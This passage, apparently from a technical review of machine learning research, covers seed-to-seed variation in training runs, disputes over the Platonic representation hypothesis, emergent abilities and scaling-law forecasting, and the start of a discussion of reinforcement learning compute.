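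Bu and colleagues also extended their method to benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible ending for a passage, they found a shared curve after converting accuracy to a logarithmic scale. But each benchmark needs its own fit, and a few results didn't follow the pattern. In Abra, the best balance between model size and data depended on how the researchers measured image quality. By two measures, it was better to grow the data faster than the model, and by two others it was better to grow the model faster, although the models' training losses had followed a single curve.

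## Whether separate training runs reach the same solution

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed usually end with similar losses but very different weights. The resulting models often answer individual questions differently, even when their overall scores match. Their representations, the patterns of internal activations that encode each input, are more similar. How much more depends on the measure, and researchers argued about it for much of 2026.

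### Reordered neurons and straight lines

Some differences in weights have no effect on what a network does. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore has 1,000! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 2,500 digits.

To compare two trained networks, researchers often check the loss on the straight line between them. They mix the two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, in proportions α and 1 − α, and look for the mixture whose loss L rises furthest above the same mix of the two original losses. That rise is the barrier:

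barrier = largest value of L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)

If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and researchers usually say they lie in the same basin. When Wen and colleagues ran this kind of test on two checkpoints from a single run, the loss dipped in the middle, whereas it usually rises between separate runs.

Neuron order alone can create a barrier between two networks. A network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of x. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the other outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. The neurons' input weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons changes the input weights to −1 and 1, but the network still computes the absolute value of x. Halfway between the two networks' weights, both input weights are 0, so the network outputs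 0 for every x. Putting the neurons back in the same order removes the barrier.

Earlier studies found that reordering neurons can bring some independently trained networks into the same basin. If that always worked, separate runs would be finding the same solution with the neurons in a different order.

### How small a change is enough

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a small image network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, copied it at some point, and changed one copy slightly. Both copies then trained on the same batches in the same order, with no other source of randomness.

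Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier between the finished networks. The same small changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. At the halfway point, a change had to be about 10% as large as the initial random weights to produce any barrier.

In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar turning point with changes of size 10^−7. In the image network VGG-16, a barrier appeared only if they made the change before about step 2,500. In ResNet-20, the turning point came between steps 100 and 500. Runs that separated early also made different predictions on test images. A change of 10^−7 is about the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 1, so small rounding differences could plausibly have the same effect, in which case fixing the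 seed may not be enough to reproduce a run.

Reordering the neurons didn't lower the barriers in Kwok's experiments, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions. This isn't proof, because the matching method may not find the best order. But the same method does lower barriers between networks with different starting weights, so it would be odd if it failed only on networks that began as copies.

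The sensitivity isn't strictly chaos, since the distance between the copies didn't grow exponentially. Longer warmup, larger batches and a wider, shallower network made runs less sensitive, while Adam and weight decay made them more sensitive. Even a wide, shallow network with ten times the usual warmup had barriers between copies after changes at the start of training.

Fine-tuning is far more stable because it begins from a trained network, but more pretraining doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a small language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining could also reduce stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with billions of parameters, on mathematics problems. This matters to developers who merge fine-tuned models by averaging their weights,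 because if there is a barrier between the models, the average will be worse than the models that went into it.

Nobody has done the equivalent experiment on large language model pretraining. The early sensitive period is well supported for small image networks, but its length at larger scales is unknown.

### Fifty runs of small language models

For language models, the most useful evidence comes from repeating pretraining with different random seeds. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten seeds per size including the original. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and covered about 300 billion tokens. The seed changed the starting weights, the order of the documents, and how the software packed them into passages.

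Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but the answers behind it were less so. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (share of matching answers − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

At the end of training, models trained with different random seeds had a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.5 on two science tests. If each question has four options and models choose each equally often, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5%. Two runs with the same score could therefore answer more than a third of the questions differently.

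Agreement between the models (κ) peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when they had barely begun to learn. The researchers suspect that the models were all giving the same wrong default answers. By step 10,000, κ had fallen to about 0.5, and it stayed there while each model settled on its own final answers.

These models got many questions wrong, and there are more wrong answers than right ones, so agreement should be higher among models that answer nearly everything correctly. Zhou, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fits this. When two image classifiers train separately on the same data, they disagree on a share of test images roughly equal to their error rate.

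Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were models of the largest size, 410 million parameters (seeds 3 and 4), and they were the only runs with loss spikes. If spikes were equally likely in all fifty runs, the chance that two spiking runs would both be of the largest size is only about 4%. This is weak evidence that the largest models were more fragile, since it rests on two runs.

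The outliers' weights also developed unusually. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and the spread of their singular values, to sort checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers left the third state early, skipped the fourth and later fell back to an earlier one. They began to deviate long before their scores dropped. The method isn't yet practical as an early warning, because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final score reliably.

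A developer who repeats one of these runs can expect about the same average score, though some individual capabilities may appear in only some seeds. The models also contained similar information, since simple classifiers could extract grammar, topic and sentiment from their representations about equally well across seeds. The representations may still have been arranged differently, because a classifier can learn to extract the same information from many arrangements.

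### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A much stronger claim is that networks arrange information in the same way even when their designs and types of training data differ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". An image and its caption are two views of the same event, so a good image model and a good language model should place that event in a similar position relative to other events. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know the world only from its shadows.

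The argument is that training on more varied data and tasks leaves fewer suitable representations. Many representations are good enough for one task, but each added task rules out those that can't support it. A small network may be unable to express any of the remaining representations well, and two small networks can fall short in different ways. A large network is more likely to reach one. If this is right, larger models and more varied data should make separate runs more alike.

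Huh and colleagues tested the idea with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and found that better language models arranged the captions more like the vision models arranged the images.

### Two ways to measure similarity

Comparing representations number by number would make no sense, since the neurons are in different orders and the lists have different lengths. Researchers compare the relations between inputs instead. The first measure, neighbour overlap, takes each input's k nearest neighbours in both models and counts how many are the same:

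neighbour overlap = average of (shared neighbours / k)

The second is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, subtract the average representation, then take the dot product of every pair of inputs. This gives a table of similarities, K. CKA treats the two tables as long lists of numbers and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

CKA = (K₁ · K₂) / (length of K₁ × length of K₂)

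A score of 1 means that the tables are identical up to an overall scale.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two models place six words on a line:

| Words | Positions in model A | Positions in model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat, kitten | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| car, van | 10, 11 | 20, 21 |
| oak, elm | 20, 21 | 10, 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so neighbour overlap with k = 1 is perfect. CKA is only 0.25, because cats are closer to cars in one model and closer to trees in the other. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap, with k = 10, after CKA showed only a weak trend.

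### Does the similarity survive calibration?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common. With n inputs and representations d numbers long, the CKA of two sets of random numbers grows roughly with d/n, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which rises by chance with the number of comparisons. Width affects neighbour overlap much less, because the overlap expected by chance for k neighbours is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 in this test, however wide the models are.

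Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, recalculate the highest score, and repeat this many times. The level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

An observed score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.33, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

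Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are close together but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

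However, the correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the threshold follows whichever pair of layers has the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose a middle or final layer in advance instead of searching for the best pair, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families they tested. They consider global convergence an open question.

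Neither trend is very robust. The LLaMA-1 comparison covered only three model sizes. In another family, BLOOMZ, the trend in neighbour overlap at mid depth went from 0.84 to −0.92 when Shi and colleagues dropped a step that clips extreme values before the comparison. Since preprocessing can reverse the direction of the trend, it's hard to put much weight on it.

### Larger test sets

Neighbour overlap can also overstate agreement when the set of images is small. In a set of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may not be very close. Both models might match a photograph of a car with the only other car in the set. With millions of images, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars at the same angle, while the language model's might be captions about the same make.

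Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by measuring what share of the 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10) a vision model, DINOv2, had in common with a language model, OpenLLaMA. This overlap fell from 0.135 on the 1,024 original pairs to 0.008 when there were 15 million to choose from. The models then shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred, though that is still thousands of times the chance level. Two vision models, or two language models, kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% as neighbours at every dataset size, the overlap between vision and language models was stable.

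So the models agree about broad categories and much less about details. Longer captions closed part of the gap, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't be the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models did not continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The models had become more capable without becoming more like DINOv2.

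Shi and colleagues argue that at least part of the fall comes from the test and not the models, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter and shorter distances as the set grows. They measured how fast this happens for different kinds of pairs, using sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned images:

| Pair of models | Exponent of the fall | Overlap left after doubling the set |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | −0.57 | 67% |
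| Two vision models | −0.21 | 86% |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | −0.01 | 99% |
| Chance | −1.00 | 50% |

The third row is the most relevant to repeated training. Runs of the same 410-million-parameter model seem to share fine detail as well as broad categories, at least in how they arrange captions, although the comparison covered only four pairs. The dispute over the Platonic hypothesis is mostly about whether very different models agree, and two runs of one model could agree even if very different models don't.

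### The same neighbours at different distances

Models may share relations between inputs that go beyond immediate neighbours, but not share distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. In the 204 model pairs, the proportion of links in common generally rose with model size, even after calibration.

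They then gave full credit for a shared link only if the two models also agreed on its length. When a 10% mismatch in length earned about 39% of full credit, the score fell to 35% of its original value, and the matching score for nearest neighbours fell to 39%. With a rule ten times stricter, both fell to about 6%, and the growth with model size faded. So the models agree much more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

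The spanning-tree test mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour test, so it is weaker evidence of global agreement than it looks. A spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. They also checked whether one model's distances were a stretched version of the other's, which would preserve the order of all distances. Allowing for uneven stretching explained almost none of the remaining difference, so the models order many distances differently.

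Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why different models might place the same items near each other. In their theory, a representation is a sum of a few attributes, such as "animal" or "small", plus some noise. An item has the same attributes in every model, but their weights and directions differ between models. Items with many attributes in common end up close together in every model, while the exact distances depend on the weights.

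Their theory also predicts that models should agree less on rare things, because they have seen fewer examples of them. The researchers found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones. The results are consistent with noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would be 10 times noisier. If that holds more generally, more varied data could increase agreement by giving models more tasks in common, as Huh and colleagues argue, but could also reduce it by adding rare items.

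### Before and after the decision

Similarity between models can also vary by layer. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, commonsense and common misconceptions to 14 language models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models fell from 0.875 before that point to 0.274 after it.

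They interpret this as models encoding a problem in similar ways and then working out the answer differently. The drop was large in almost every pair. However, untrained models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 on the same problems, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the early similarity may come from the shared transformer design. Training seems to have made the models less alike by this measure, the opposite of what one would expect under the Platonic hypothesis.

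The scores are also uncalibrated, and every model's width exceeds the number of problems, a condition in which chance similarity is highest. The paper separately reports an average of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the layers were paired differently for the two averages. The direction of the change is plausible, but the size of the gap needs confirmation.

Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (similarity score 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). If models were converging on reality, we would expect more similarity where they succeed. The difference was clear in science and misconceptions, tiny in commonsense, and reversed in mathematics, where the similarity score was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics allows fewer correct methods,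 so the models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

### What agreement at one level implies about the others

Agreement carries over in some directions and not in others:

| If two networks have | They also have | They can still differ in |
|---|---|---|
| the same weights after reordering | the same outputs and the same relations between inputs | nothing that affects behaviour |
| no barrier between them | no rise in loss when someone averages their weights | individual answers |
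| the same outputs for every input | the same loss and accuracy | weights and representations |
| the same distances between inputs at one layer | the same neighbours at that layer | weights, later layers and outputs |
| the same accuracy | nothing else in common, necessarily | which questions they get right |

The third row is the least obvious. Suppose a network's last step adds two internal numbers, a and b. Another network could store 10a and b, then multiply the first by 0.1 before adding. Both networks would give the same output for every input, so no amount of data could show which is better. But in the second network, the distances between the stored values for different inputs would depend almost entirely on a.

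More tasks can narrow down what a network computes and still leave open how it represents the information it uses, which is a problem for the argument that more tasks leave fewer solutions. Shi and colleagues showed this with linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Under plain gradient descent from ordinary random weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each sample size met their standards for matching neighbours, distances or centered kernel alignment (CKA). With unlimited data, none of 500 pairs did.

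With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 training examples. Weight decay favours small weights, and storing 10a and then shrinking it takes larger weights than storing a, so training settles on one of the equivalent versions. Starting from very small weights had a similar effect. In this case, whether separate runs reached the same representation depended on the training method, not the amount of data.

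Real networks may agree more than this simple case suggests. When Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 images without weight decay, they expected runs to agree unreliably on neighbours, but all 96 pairs of runs agreed. Most large language models also train with weight decay. In Kwok's experiments, however, weight decay made runs more likely to end in different basins, so a setting that brings representations together doesn't necessarily bring weights together.

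## Why some capabilities appear suddenly at larger scale

A language model's loss can fall smoothly while some of its abilities appear abruptly, because the loss is an average over all tokens and a single ability may affect very few of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.00005, too little to see on a plot, but the score on a test of that skill could rise from almost 0% to 100%. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some of the apparent suddenness comes from how they score tests, and some from training only one model of each size.

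### The 2022 claim and the 2023 reply

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's examples, scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb well above it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

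Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. But PaLM, a later model of the same general design, did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, which extrapolating from the GPT-3 results would not have predicted.

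Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all 10 are right. The score is then p^10:

| p | Loss per token | Average number of tokens right | Answers with all 10 right |
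|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |

As p rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the score rises from about 3% to 60%, but the average number of correct tokens rises only from 7 to 9.5. A small test can make the jump look even sharper. At p = 0.5 the true score is 0.1%, so a test with 100 questions would give a score of zero about nine times out of ten.

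Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks with abrupt jumps, the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were flat. But they also found jumps on classification tasks, where the model only chooses between a few options, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold, because the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.12 while the strongest wrong option stays at 0.11, the answer changes from wrong to right. If the wrong option rises to 0.13 at the same time, the answer stays wrong. To predict accuracy, researchers have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

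Many of the jumps disappear under continuous scores, but some remain. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some abilities appeared only once the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when they used continuous measures. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also concludes that metrics explain only some of the reported cases. It cites sharp changes during single training runs, both in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

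### Runs that split into two groups

Some of the remaining jumps come from chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't.

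The most common score jumped sharply at a particular size, but the average score and the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right rose more gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs suddenly became possible. One-layer models were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on but never managed longer ones, however wide the models were. This ability therefore seems to require a minimum size, though one well below the size at which most runs succeed.

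Zhao and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the runs still formed two groups.

Pretraining a language model hundreds of times would take too much compute, so for a more realistic test they used a shortcut. They took Qwen2.5, an open language model, in its 0.5-billion-parameter version, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture:

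- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near 0% because they didn't even answer in the right format.
- With 10%, one group stayed near 0% and the other scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score for guessing.
- With more than 20%, every run scored around the level of guessing or better.

The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level in every run with only 10% MMLU questions. In the smaller model, the loss on the MMLU answers also split into groups, while the loss on ordinary training text had a single peak. The randomness therefore affected this ability much more than general language modelling.

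This experiment is weaker evidence about large models than the addition results are about small ones. The runs all started from the same pretrained network, and they split mainly by whether they had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question. The experiment doesn't show that harder abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, depend on the seed in the same way.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a shallower one based on word order. With three layers, most models scored around 70% on sentences where the rules gave different answers, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% but some scored 0%, so the deeper models followed a single rule more consistently, but separate runs could still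 learn different rules.

### How one run per size creates a jump

Most plots of performance against model size show only one run at each size. An invented example shows why this can be misleading. Suppose a successful run scores 90% on some test and a failed run scores 2%, and the chance of success rises steadily with size:

| Size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | One possible set of single runs |
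|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 4 | 70% | 64% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

Someone who trained one model of each size would see a single jump from 2% to 90% about 69% of the time, most often between sizes 3 and 4, though it could come anywhere. In nearly all the other cases, a larger model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded, so the ability would seem to come and go. Either way, they would not see the steady rise in the average.

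Zhao and colleagues saw the same thing in a counting task with 250 seeds per model size. With the same data and settings, one seed's scores jumped abruptly as size increased, while another's followed an almost straight line. Over some ranges of size, the average score fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

Estimating the probability that a training run produces an ability takes many runs. If the true probability is 40%, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points takes nearly 100 runs. The ten seeds per size in *PolyPythias* are enough to show that an ability varies between runs, but not to trace exactly how its probability rises with size.

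### Attention patterns that appear abruptly

Chance explains why runs differ, but not why a given run tends to either have an ability or lack it. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause inside the *PolyPythias* models. In one test, the prompt contained a sequence ending in 8, 9 and then repeated it up to the 8, so the next token should be 9.

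The probability the models gave the right token stayed very low at first, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times for different seeds, but earlier on average in larger models. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned the task, while some of the smaller models never did.

These jumps appear in probability, which is a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing score can't explain them. They may be less sudden than they look, because for most of training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and a change between two of them could have taken up to 0.7% of the run.

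As the ability appeared, several attention heads (separate attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer) changed. Before this, two of them spread their attention almost evenly over the prompt. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that the model had to copy.

To test whether these changes caused the improvement, the researchers took the first checkpoint with the ability and the one just before it. They ran the later model on the prompt and recorded how each head divided its attention. Then they ran the earlier model on the same prompt, replacing one head's attention pattern with the same head's pattern from the later model and leaving everything else unchanged. After testing each head this way, they replaced the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together, which recovered most of the missing performance.

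The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed, but it wasn't attending to the right tokens. The method also worked for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something, and no single attention head was responsible.

The researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they then used to measure the result, which weakens the evidence. A check with several copying prompts partly eases this concern. In the 410-million-parameter models, the lists of influential heads for different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random lists. The models seem to reuse some heads across prompts, but far from all of them.

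Baherwani and colleagues then used an artificial task to study why such patterns are hard to learn gradually. The model saw 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more. Each new bit was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing only two of those three bits doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. A partly correct attention pattern therefore barely improves the model's predictions, and there are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16.

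In a one-layer transformer, the loss on each output bit stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. In one drop the researchers examined closely, two heads had just learned to attend to the right three bits. With 32 input bits instead of 16, models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on only one bit or on all of them. When the researchers nudged the attention scores towards the right bits, the long plateaus disappeared. A version with eight relevant bits out of 16 had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the nudge, but converged in under 1,000 with it.

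Giving the model more attention heads also helped, perhaps because each one is another chance to find the right pattern. That would partly explain why larger models learn these abilities sooner and more reliably. The results also fit Michaud and colleagues' theory that many small, abrupt gains add up to a smooth loss curve. But the language models all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so it isn't clear whether attention patterns also hold back more advanced abilities in much larger models.

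### How many tasks scale reliably

Sudden jumps are only one reason test scores are hard to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study by Samir Gadre and others. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss on held-out text fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

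They identify three main reasons for this:

- The text used to measure the loss matters. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on a dataset called RedPajama seemed to improve faster than models trained on C4, a large collection of web pages, when the loss was for C4 text. When the loss was for computer code, the order reversed.
- Tasks differ, and a dataset that helps with one may not help with another. The two training sets that gave different trends on CoQA gave the same trend on HellaSwag when the loss was for C4 text.
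- Details of the experiment can change the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in another study, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

A narrow range of models can also hide a trend. In the second study, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed unrelated to the loss because the models had similar losses. The trend was clearer in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range.

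The 39% figure shows that developers can't assume a benchmark will scale predictably. It doesn't mean that the other 61% of abilities appear suddenly or can never be predicted. It comes from one collection of models and one simple kind of curve, and Lourie and colleagues say better ways of measuring and fitting may overcome some of the problems.

### Equal loss and nearly equal abilities

Prediction works much better when the training data stays the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to compare models' losses on ordinary text with their losses on the correct answers to test questions. The two were related by

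task loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers. Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings barely affected this curve. Changing the architecture affected it only slightly, but changing the training data shifted it a lot.

The table compares Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model. All the models have about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. Each loss is an average over five held-out texts or five tests:

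| Training data | Text loss, Mamba | Text loss, Llama | Task loss, Mamba | Task loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 3.41 | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.61 | 3.58 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

With the same data, the two architectures' task losses differ by at most 0.16. Training Mamba on C4 instead of FineWeb-Edu raises its task loss by 0.87, although its text loss hardly changes. The architectures differ more on individual tests than on average. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two models trained on FineWeb-Edu have losses of 5.27 and 5.73.

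This doesn't contradict the 39% figure, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues predicted the loss on correct answers, not test scores. Their formula fitted Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, even though Mamba never scored better than guessing. The loss can therefore fall predictably for a long time before the score changes.

There is some evidence that accuracy also tracks pretraining loss. Du and colleagues found that transformers of different sizes performed equally well when they had the same pretraining loss and the same data. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues compared models that normalise before each layer's calculations with models that normalise after them. On several tasks that small models could already partly do, accuracy followed the same trend against pretraining loss in both designs. They warn that this relationship does not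 hold when the training data changes.

Two models trained on the same data to the same loss probably aren't guaranteed to have the same abilities. In Zhao's experiments, loss on ordinary text varied smoothly across runs, while MMLU scores split into groups. Models with equal loss should therefore perform similarly on average over many tasks, but one may have an ability the other lacks, especially near the size where that ability first becomes possible.

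### What developers can forecast

A model's performance is easiest to forecast once its training run is under way. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on records of other models' training runs. The network predicted a model's later accuracy on 66 tasks from its test scores over the first 20% of a run and the probabilities it gave to individual tokens of held-out text. The average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. The average loss evidently leaves out useful information.

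The network also predicts a range for each score. The ranges were meant to contain 80% of the results and contained 77.6%, so its uncertainty estimates were quite accurate. These predictions are useful for tracking a run, but they don't solve the harder problem of predicting an ability that only larger models have.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackle that problem by making the test easier. They might show the model part of a worked solution, or mix its predictions with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. This reveals differences between small models that would otherwise all score near zero. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the models in one family, Delphi, stayed near zero until their training compute reached about 10^22 operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 operations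 scored above 7%.

They then fit a single curve to all the results. Leaving out adjustments for the lowest and highest possible scores, it is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(aC + bH + c))

where C is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. If a were 1.5 and b were 6, an extra 0.25 of help would raise the score as much as ten times more compute. Setting H to zero then gives the forecast for a larger model without help.

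Researchers used Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

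Repeated runs also seem to help. The average error for Delphi was 3.3 points with several seeds at most of the sizes, compared with 10.2 with only the original seed at each size. The version with more seeds also included two extra compute budgets, so the seeds may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the improvement is what we would expect if averaging removes some of the luck of individual runs.

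These forecasts are for average scores on benchmarks with worked solutions, so they don't cover abilities that nobody has thought to test. The best possible forecast of whether one large run will produce a particular ability may only be a probability. In the invented example, a developer who knew the exact chance of success at size 4 would still have a 30% chance of getting a model that couldn't do the task.

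## Whether reinforcement learning scales as steadily as pretraining

Reinforcement learning can improve a model along a smooth, predictable curve, but only if the run doesn't collapse, and the forecasts tested so far are much shorter than those for pretraining. Its predictability matters more than it used to because developers now put far more computing into it. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the two stages in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) used about 5% as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, while Beam (October 2026) used more than 1.7 times as many. These figures overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which uses less of their capacity.

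### Training on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own training data, so the data changes whenever the model does. Once a grader has scored several answers to the same problem, each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = its reward − average reward for that problem

If 4 of 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1, the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The useful part of the training set therefore changes as the model improves, even if the problems stay the same.

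Errors can feed back in the same way, because an update that worsens the model's answers also worsens the next round of data. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that answers can grow longer and longer until training becomes unstable. They interrupt overlong reasoning with a phrase that tells the model to give its final answer.

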